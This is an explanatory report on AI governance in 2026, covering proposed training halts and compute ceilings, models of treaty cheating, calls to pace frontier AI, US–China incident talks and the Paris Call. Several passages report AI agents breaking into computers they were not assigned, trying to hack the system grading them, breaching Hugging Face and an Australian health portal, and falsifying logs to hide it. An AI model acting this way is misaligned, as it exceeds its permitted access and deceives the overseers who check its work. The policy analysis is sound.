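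A rough calculation shows the effect of the chip limit. If an H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would reach 10²² in about two weeks but would need four years to reach 10²⁴. A secret site with 1,000 could reach 10²⁴ in 23 days, and satellites might miss it because it would draw only about 1 megawatt. However, it would need more than six years to reach 10²⁶. With a low ceiling, inspectors could therefore miss a small site for months and still have time to find it before it reached a hundred times the limit.

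That margin would disappear if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could do it without permission. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, saved about two years' worth of compute by itself.

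The treaty would therefore also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues call "normally a bad idea". Governments would forbid work that makes general AI models more capable or that could defeat the inspections. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Officials would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence to look for forbidden projects. But an idea leaves far less evidence than a data centre, and a government that wanted to hide a small research group could probably do so. It would have more trouble later, when it needed thousands of chips to use the group's findings.

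People could keep using existing AI models, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars. This would preserve much of AI's economic value, but it would also let people use existing models for AI research, which has become a more serious problem since the proposal appeared in November 2025. Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before AI could do much of the work of AI research, because controlling how people use existing models would require more intrusive checks than controlling training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that AI was already helping to build its successors across the industry. A treaty signed now would therefore have to limit some uses of existing models too.

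### What would make Washington and Beijing sign

Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough to sign in 2025, but they are counting on that changing. Leaders who believed there was even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should want to stop everyone, including themselves, from building superintelligence, because it would endanger them wherever it was built. Under the treaty, each government would secure an end to the other's programme, which it can't do by pausing alone. In the meantime, the two governments could start with small steps, such as measures to build confidence and make each side's AI work more transparent.

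The United States would give up its lead, while China would give up the chance to overtake it but would no longer risk falling further behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it in second place permanently. An equal ceiling for both countries meets that objection better than a slowdown designed to preserve the American lead.

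China would have to consider what happens if a treaty halting AI training fails. Anthropic describes the democracies' lead in compute as substantial, so American companies could resume training with more chips than their Chinese competitors. That might reassure American negotiators, but China might ask for a limit on chip stocks as well as on training.

### How a halt would end

Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that its methods work on superintelligence. They would also want strong protection against misuse and an internationally monitored project to build superintelligence cautiously.

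Finke examined how such a halt might end, assuming that China and the NATO countries had signed it. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has done its job. They mostly deal with members that want to leave early. Finke would raise the compute limit in steps as the danger fell. The condition for each step would be chosen mainly for how well it reflects the real level of danger, and then, in descending order of weight, for how much freedom it leaves governments, how easily they can check it, and whether earlier treaties have used something similar.

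If a limit on frontier AI expires on a fixed date, everyone can tell when it ends, but the date doesn't show whether AI has become safe. If the limit were due to expire in January 2032, companies might spend 2031 collecting chips and data for the restart. A council of experts could better judge whether the danger had passed, but governments might not trust it, or might care about unemployment when the council was asked only about extinction. Companies would also stand to gain or lose a great deal of money from the council's decision.

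Finke proposes halting frontier AI development for a fixed period and creating an organisation at the start to set the conditions for going further. This would make the agreement easier to sign, since governments wouldn't first have to agree on when AI is safe. But they would be signing without knowing what conditions they had to meet, and the country that most wanted to resume would have a strong reason to block strict ones.

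Governments could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances. Finke recommends four months' notice, while about seven in ten of 86 other international agreements required more. Even without an exit clause, international law allows a state to leave a treaty after some fundamental changes that nobody foresaw, and Finke thinks an outside country overtaking the members in AI might qualify.

### The advantage of cheating first

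A common objection to any halt is that it rewards the first country to break it. How large the reward would be depends on the kind of agreement, according to the model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of two states, and winning a race is worth W. A race ends in catastrophe with probability r. If it doesn't, the state that broke the agreement first wins with probability p. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0, so the agreement is stable if

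W(1 − r)p < 1.

With W = 1.5 and r = 0.1, a government does better by not cheating as long as p is below about 0.74. With W = 2, p would have to be below about 0.56, which is only slightly better than the odds in an even race. So a government that wants to dominate the world is much harder to hold to an agreement than one that mainly wants to be safe.

The same condition shows why a state in the lead might refuse to join. If the United States thought it had an 80 per cent chance of winning, it would value racing at 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the agreement. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent, or if China offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than racing.

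Aarne and Petrie compare chips that only report what they are doing with chips that block forbidden computations under rules no single state can change. If a state secretly unlocked its blocking chips, its rivals' chips would stay locked while it got ahead. With chips that only report, rivals could restart as soon as they discovered the breach, so the cheater would gain less. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect the reporting design to be more stable, unless a breach lasting only hours could bring victory or catastrophe.

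The argument assumes that the other side can restart quickly, which is less likely after a long halt. A country that had obeyed the research ban for ten years might have few people left who knew how to build a frontier model, while the cheater's secret team would have kept up its skills. The model also gives losing the same value as catastrophe, though Aarne and Petrie admit that most states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. If losing were worth 0.3, the limit on p in the first example would fall from 0.74 to about 0.68.

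### Slowing down without stopping

Some people in the industry want a slowdown instead of a halt. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, cautiously welcomed the letter. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh its costs, especially if governments regulated badly. But they want the United States to prepare, partly by developing ways for countries that distrust each other to verify an agreement. If automated research became dangerous enough, they would want companies to move people and chips from the riskiest work to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

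In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI now speeds up AI research. The other is an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents (programs that act on their own) attacked computers they had not been asked to attack and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet.

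The September essay proposes three steps, during which companies would keep training new models. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with governments helping where competition law prevents such agreements. Third, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

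In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a law requiring risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators, along with speed limits to stop AI from entirely taking over its own improvement. One suggestion is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, whereas Scher and colleagues consider timescales of decades.

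### Safety talks without chips

Under the proposal in Amodei's September essay, American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), he argues that if they slowed further, Chinese projects would pull ahead, and might then lose control of their systems or gain the power to dominate democracies militarily.

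The leader in the race model does something similar when everyone's capability is public, using its lead for safety. But the lead may be too short. Finke cites an estimate of about seven months, while Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for alignment research. The United States would have to lengthen its lead or persuade China to slow down too.

In his September essay, Amodei asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to act against smuggling and remote access, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Anthropic had made a similar case in testimony to a US Senate committee, where Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could help China catch up.

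According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the essay describes four levels of agreement for coordinating with China. The lowest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and the highest is a full pause. The third is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which Amodei models on the SALT missile agreements. Satellites could count missile silos, but they cannot measure how fast an AI system is improving itself.

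China's reaction was hostile, as the title of Stan's article suggests. Even without the chip controls, China might see little reason to slow down. Chan (2026) explains in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies have less compute and think AI that might escape control is still far off. The Chinese government worries more about chatbots that contradict its position on Taiwan or stir up unrest. It has started paying more attention to cyberattacks, so a narrow agreement on those might be possible sooner.

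The New Indian Express places Amodei's plan in the situation that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, and argues that only a greater fear of catastrophe in China would end that situation. This is a little too strong, because compute is part of the model's gap between the United States and China, so chip controls could reduce China's chance of overtaking a cautious leader. But the controls would not make China want an agreement. Amodei would keep them during the talks, which leaves the United States with little to offer except safety. Salib thinks the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to bring China to a mutual deal. A promise to relax some controls in return for verified restraint might be more attractive, but it would mean selling chips to the rival Amodei fears most.

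Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions whether a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei says. A country with a better model would still need factories, minerals and trained soldiers to field drones. Bauschard also warns that a large American lead could frighten China into attacking first. The objection to chip controls is partly about safety. The controls may buy time for careful work, but they may also make the rivalry more bitter, and in the race model greater enmity leads teams to take fewer precautions.

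### What a delay would cost

Slowing AI down could delay cures. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.

About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Even if advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. On the same assumption, a 20-year delay would have to reduce it by about 15 points, which is impossible if the risk is only 10 per cent. The calculation leaves out future generations, whose interests would favour caution, and the benefits people would continue to get from existing AI. But it shows that a short slowdown is much easier to justify than a halt lasting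 decades. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year delay might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that could last longer because nobody knows how hard alignment will be.

### Who profits from going slower

Amodei's company also has a commercial interest in the rules. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Requiring a certificate for every powerful model could protect the companies that already hold certificates. According to The New Indian Express, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI persuaded President Trump in August 2026 to drop a proposed self-regulator for the industry, arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories.

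The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed Amodei's September essay, but none named a speed, so their endorsements did not commit them to a particular pace. Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as explaining that "whoever wins AI wins".

The danger can be real even if some people who warn about it have a commercial motive. The treaty's supporters at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sell no AI models, and they want much tighter limits than Amodei does. Which companies a rule would hold back matters more than its supporters' motives. A ceiling on the most powerful models restricts the leading company most, while expensive paperwork for every model burdens small competitors more.

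The evaluators' independence is a better test of good faith. Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, but as The New Indian Express notes, bank examiners work for the regulator. Anthropic chose its evaluators and kept a narrow right to remove passages from their reports. A government could make the evaluators independent of the company by appointing and paying them. In an agreement between rival countries, each side would also want a say in who inspected the other.

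### Too little, or too hard to check

Scher and colleagues argue against continuing carefully and stopping later if necessary, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who can run it. They also consider using AI to do the alignment research an irresponsible gamble, because the early systems might themselves be untrustworthy.

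Amodei replies that researchers need capable models to learn from. He compares pausing in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and says current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can investigate how to prevent it. This is a good argument against having paused in 2023 but a weaker one for building the next generation, since Amodei himself calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" for this research.

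Pacing might be easier for governments to accept, but it would be harder for rivals to verify. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. Inspectors can check a ceiling on training by counting chips and calculations. To check a 60-day wait, they would have to know when a new model was finished, how much stronger it was than the last one, and whether anyone had used it for research. An evaluator embedded at an American company could find this out, but China and the United States would each have to let the other's evaluators, or neutral ones, into their best laboratories, where they would also see how close the race was.

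## What governments agreed on AI in 2026

In 2026, the United States and China agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to the American side, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. They did not agree to slow AI development or to let each other's evaluators into their laboratories. A few other governments signed a declaration in Paris, and the UN Secretary-General asked every country to do more.

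### How the talks began

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. During the visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol to keep hostile groups outside government from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). The following week, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, gave a broader reason for the talks, saying the two leading AI powers needed to work together to develop and govern AI for everyone's benefit (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

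Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, led these talks. He took a larger part in AI policy after American banks warned that advanced models could leave their payment systems open to attack, according to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026). One of those systems, the Federal Reserve's Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first three months of 2026. China has reason to share the banks' fear, since many of its exporters take payment in dollars.

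The danger became more concrete in July, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were still developing had broken into other organisations' computers. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia is an American ally, but if a similar agent had entered a Chinese ministry's computers at a tense time, Beijing might have mistaken it for an American attack.

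### The wording of the September agreement

After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments each published a list of results. AI is the seventh of eight items on the Chinese list. Under that item, the two sides agree to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and a "communication channel for AI incidents" (Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026)).

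The American version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is nearly identical but replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use this term, which does not appear on Xinhua's English list. The difference matters little in practice because the US government uses the term for all AI, so an "SI incident" could involve an ordinary program.

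In both versions, the two governments promised to exchange views and set up a channel, but neither promised to report any particular kind of incident, answer a report or supply evidence.

The dialogue is part of the trade talks. Bessent leads it with He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who negotiates on trade. China's Commerce Ministry announced that they held the first session during trade consultations on 20–23 September (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). This arrangement lets the two men discuss AI often, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The two militaries have agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

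### What would trigger a notice

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear in September which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what the governments would tell each other. The specialists VOA interviewed suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

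A break-in like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. Officials might stop reading notices carefully if a low threshold produced too many of them, but under a high threshold they might hear nothing until the hospital had closed.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government is unlikely to announce its own attack, so the channel would mostly help with accidents and with attacks by criminals or terrorists. Sisson thinks news of an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both presidents quickly.

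The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when each promised to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Both knew roughly what such an incident would look like. AI incidents vary much more, and a government may not know about one unless a company reports it. Triolo therefore thinks both countries first need domestic rules that make their large AI companies report serious incidents.

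Suppose an American AI agent damages a Chinese network, and Beijing thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it was an accident. Beijing expects Washington to report 90 per cent of real accidents, but also to report 30 per cent of deliberate attacks as accidents. If Beijing receives a notice, its estimate of the chance of an accident should rise to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.18), or about 67 per cent. If it receives none, its estimate should fall to about 9 per cent. So once a channel for these notices exists, silence makes a deliberate attack seem more likely, even if the only reason for the silence is that a company has not told its government.

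Evidence would make a notice more convincing. If Washington had to supply records that it could fake for only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks, a notice would raise the probability that the incident was an accident to about 92 per cent. But the Hugging Face agents tried to falsify the logs that investigators would want to see. Genuine records might also show Beijing how an American model gets into a network. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information, another instance of the transparency-security tradeoff.

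A government may also ignore the channel in a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. If one government keeps an accident secret, the other may still find out. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. The owner of a hacked network may also notice the break-in, but an AI system that escapes control inside its own laboratory may leave no trace abroad.

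### The reasons each side gave

Bessent explained the American position in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences.

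Exchanging test methods may be the most useful of these plans, because inspectors can't check a limit on dangerous models until both governments accept a way of measuring the danger. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent had earlier mentioned AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, as possible subjects for later talks. Both governments could reduce these risks without giving up anything they want to use against each other.

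The same speech shows the economic motive. Bessent complained that Americans had come to depend too much on foreign supplies and called for a more balanced relationship. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, replied that both countries would gain from cooperation and lose from confrontation (Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026)). But neither the dialogue nor the channel opens any market for AI products. The September summit's trade results concern tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction.

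Chinese officials described the dialogue as a contribution to world governance. Guo called it an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, and said the UN should have the central role. During the September visit, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "is always under human control", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

Chinese state television was blunter in late August, before the September talks, when it published two conditions for discussing AI. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes them in translation. First, the two sides had to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. Second, the United States should investigate its own companies and submit them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models.

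The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, considers the second condition mostly met. State prosecutors are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. But this assessment is too generous, because the federal government's framework for reviewing new models is secret and China cannot know how strict it is. The Chinese condition is, at least in part, a request for some verification of American companies.

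The think tank also suggests a less public motive. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an American model that escaped control could cause chaos in China, so Beijing would have good reason to ask how the United States supervises its laboratories. No official has confirmed this reading, but it fits the demand for audits better than Guo's general remarks do.

Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress recommended an emergency channel, a definition of a genuine security threat, regular meetings about slowing down, publication of safety research, and a joint presidential statement on losing control of AI. The governments agreed to the channel and set a date for another meeting, though not one about slowing down. The Chinese list of results includes no definition, no promise to publish safety research, and no statement about loss of control.

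### Humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

Bessent described the promise in three slightly different ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a major operation without a human. The first version would forbid ship guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, which many navies have had for decades. The last would let drones choose their own targets once an officer had ordered the operation. Without an agreed text, each military can follow the version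 it prefers.

The two countries had made a narrower promise in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States had already made such a commitment in 2022, so only China's was new.

The Shenzhen promise covers far more decisions, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control". If an AI system proposes 600 targets an hour and one officer has to approve each one, the officer has six seconds per target. A human is involved every time, but the machine is making most of the decisions. The Pentagon's rules, which date from 2012, require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and leave commanders to decide what is appropriate. Under Bessent's looser wording, the United States could probably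 keep the Shenzhen promise without changing anything.

Even if the text were precise, the promise would be as hard to verify as a limit on AI weapons. An army could switch to automatic approval once inspectors left, and it would not let a rival study its command network. The nuclear promise involves fewer people and decisions, but the secrets are even more sensitive.

Still, each government has its own reasons to keep such a promise, because a machine that started a war by mistake would endanger its owner too. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. Having a person there to make that judgment was as much in the Soviet Union's interest as in the United States'.

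The temptation to break the promise will grow if AI makes fighting faster. An army that waits for human approval could lose to one that doesn't, so each side may automate its decisions because it suspects the other of doing so. This is the trust dilemma from the debate about racing to superintelligence. A public promise can help a little, since officers on both sides can use it to argue against automation and it shows each government that the other also sees the danger. But it can't reassure a general who has seen evidence that the other side is cheating.

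The promise that humans will always make the decisions also makes it harder for a president to blame a machine for an attack, which gives governments a reason to supervise their machines properly. But it could make a real accident harder to explain through the new incident channel, because a government that said the machine acted alone would be admitting that it broke its promise.

### What the Paris Call asks for

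On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers in Paris and by video. The leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone took part, as did Bessent, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

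Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). At least three of the governments whose leaders took part therefore did not sign that day. Neither did the United States, China, Google or Meta. Macron nevertheless wrote afterwards that he had obtained "commitments from everyone" (NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026)).

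The signatories promise a common framework for assessing the most advanced models. It would cover misuse in cyberattacks and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as loss of control. They would add non-sensitive results to a public collection, in a standard format. They also promise to improve early warnings about serious incidents, and will study whether to create a special international mechanism for cooperation.

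Developers would publish what they know about their models' abilities and risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut them down. Governments would provide confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in other countries.

The Paris Call contains more that outsiders could check than anything the United States and China agreed on. Independent evaluators can discover that a company has falsely described a model, and whistleblowers can reveal incidents it hid. But The Next Web notes that the text promises outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no common limits on risk. The French announcement gives no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). It also doesn't describe any way to check whether the governments keep their own promises.

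The list of signatories also gives some evidence of the companies' motives. Anthropic had already promised outside evaluators broad access in September, so signing committed it to little that it wasn't already planning to do. Its competitors Google and Meta didn't sign. If a government bought AI only from signatories, the voluntary standard would give them a commercial advantage, much as certification does for timber companies, but the Paris Call contains no such request.

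### What countries without frontier AI want

A health ministry in Sierra Leone can't test a frontier model thoroughly, and it has little influence over the company that made it. Free test results would help the ministry choose a model, and early warnings would give it time to disconnect an unsafe system. If a foreign AI agent damaged its hospitals, clearer rules on responsibility might help it claim compensation. Countries like Sierra Leone have few models of their own to limit, so they mostly want information, protection and some influence over others' decisions.

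Richer countries in this position also have expertise to offer. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed using Britain's AI Security Institute for this work, and wants to make AI a priority when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He also spoke of AI's promise in treating cancer and dementia. Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi supported closer technical exchanges but stressed that countries might supervise models in different ways. Japan evidently wants to share test methods without having to adopt other countries' rules.

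On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Working through the UN would give small countries a voice they don't have in talks between the United States and China. In August 2025 the General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI, which could supply some of the evidence for the framework.

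China says it wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, which appeals to countries that resent American dominance. It has also founded a World AI Cooperation Organization and encourages its companies to release models that anyone can download. The United States is much less willing to give the UN power over AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that Washington rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

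China risks little by supporting the UN as long as the United States blocks attempts to give it strong powers. China's attitude to inspections would be a better test of its support. "Independent oversight" would have to include Chinese laboratories, and China has a veto in the Security Council.

A year is a short time for the task Guterres set. Governments agreed on a convention on nuclear accident warnings within five months of Chernobyl, but they took more than two decades to agree on a chemical weapons convention with inspectors. By November 2027 they might agree on a common rule for reporting AI incidents. An organisation that could inspect American and Chinese data centres would almost certainly take longer.

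### Which promises anyone can check

None of the agreements between the United States and China provides for verification.

| Agreement or proposal | What it promises | Provision for checking |
|---|---|---|
| US–China nuclear statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | An exchange of views on risks and benefits | None, though each side can see whether the other attends |
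| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | A way to communicate about incidents | None |
| Shenzhen promise, November 2026, as Bessent described it | Human involvement in major military decisions | None announced |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Model testing, incident warnings, protection for whistleblowers | Outside testing of companies' models, but no checks on governments |
| Guterres's proposal, November 2026 | A global framework within a year | Independent oversight, which governments would still have to negotiate |

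The lack of checks matters little for the dialogue, because a country that learns nothing from the talks can stop attending. The incident channel needs more checking, because a false or missing notice could mislead a government during a crisis. For the military promise, the lack of checks is a serious weakness, since one side might gain a great deal in a war by secretly breaking it.

### Why Washington and Beijing agreed on so little

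One explanation is that each government wants to lead. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way. In May, Bessent had said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead. In September, he told Congress that it mattered "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. The rule requiring a licence to rent American chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

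The American and Chinese governments have both promised "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", but they seem to understand fairness differently. Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said fairness included "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" (Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, an article from a Chinese-sponsored supplement). American officials openly seek a lasting advantage in AI. China also wants to lead, and would probably interpret fairness less strictly if it were ahead.

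Distrust is another explanation, since each side could point to the other's behaviour as a reason not to pause. On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". Taken literally, this means proof of Chinese restraint might change his mind. Chinese state television had complained that Americans wanted to restrict China without first controlling their own companies, and Chinese commentators treated Amodei's proposal to slow down as a plan to keep China behind.

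Trump's remarks suggest that distrust was not the main obstacle on the American side. If he wants to leave AI exactly where it is and believes that his rival agrees, he isn't seeking any limit that would need verifying. This fits Aarne and Petrie's model, in which a state that is confident enough of winning prefers to race. Better inspection technology would not have changed the result in September. It might matter more after another serious accident, if the United States began to want limits but feared that China would cheat.

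The wish to lead doesn't explain why the two countries hadn't defined which incidents to report by September, since neither would have fallen behind by doing so. The simplest explanation is that the work had hardly begun. They also lacked the domestic reporting rules that Triolo considers necessary.

Several specialists think small talks have to come before treaties. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow, because China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up. He still thought talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit". Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, held a similar but more hopeful view after the May summit, which it thought had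 made the discussion of AI more pragmatic.

History offers some support for this. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and on a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. They limited their long-range missiles in 1972. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, which may explain both the hotline and the test ban. The United States and China set up a presidential hotline in 1998 and a military one in 2008, but no arms treaty followed.

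Their earlier talks on AI are also inconclusive. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and the nuclear statement came six months later. Those meetings did not continue under the next American administration, which had to start a new dialogue. But AI stayed on the agenda after the change of president, and the Shenzhen promise goes further than the nuclear one.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A written threshold for which incidents require notice would be modest enough for them to agree on there, and it would let each side see whether the other used the channel when it should.
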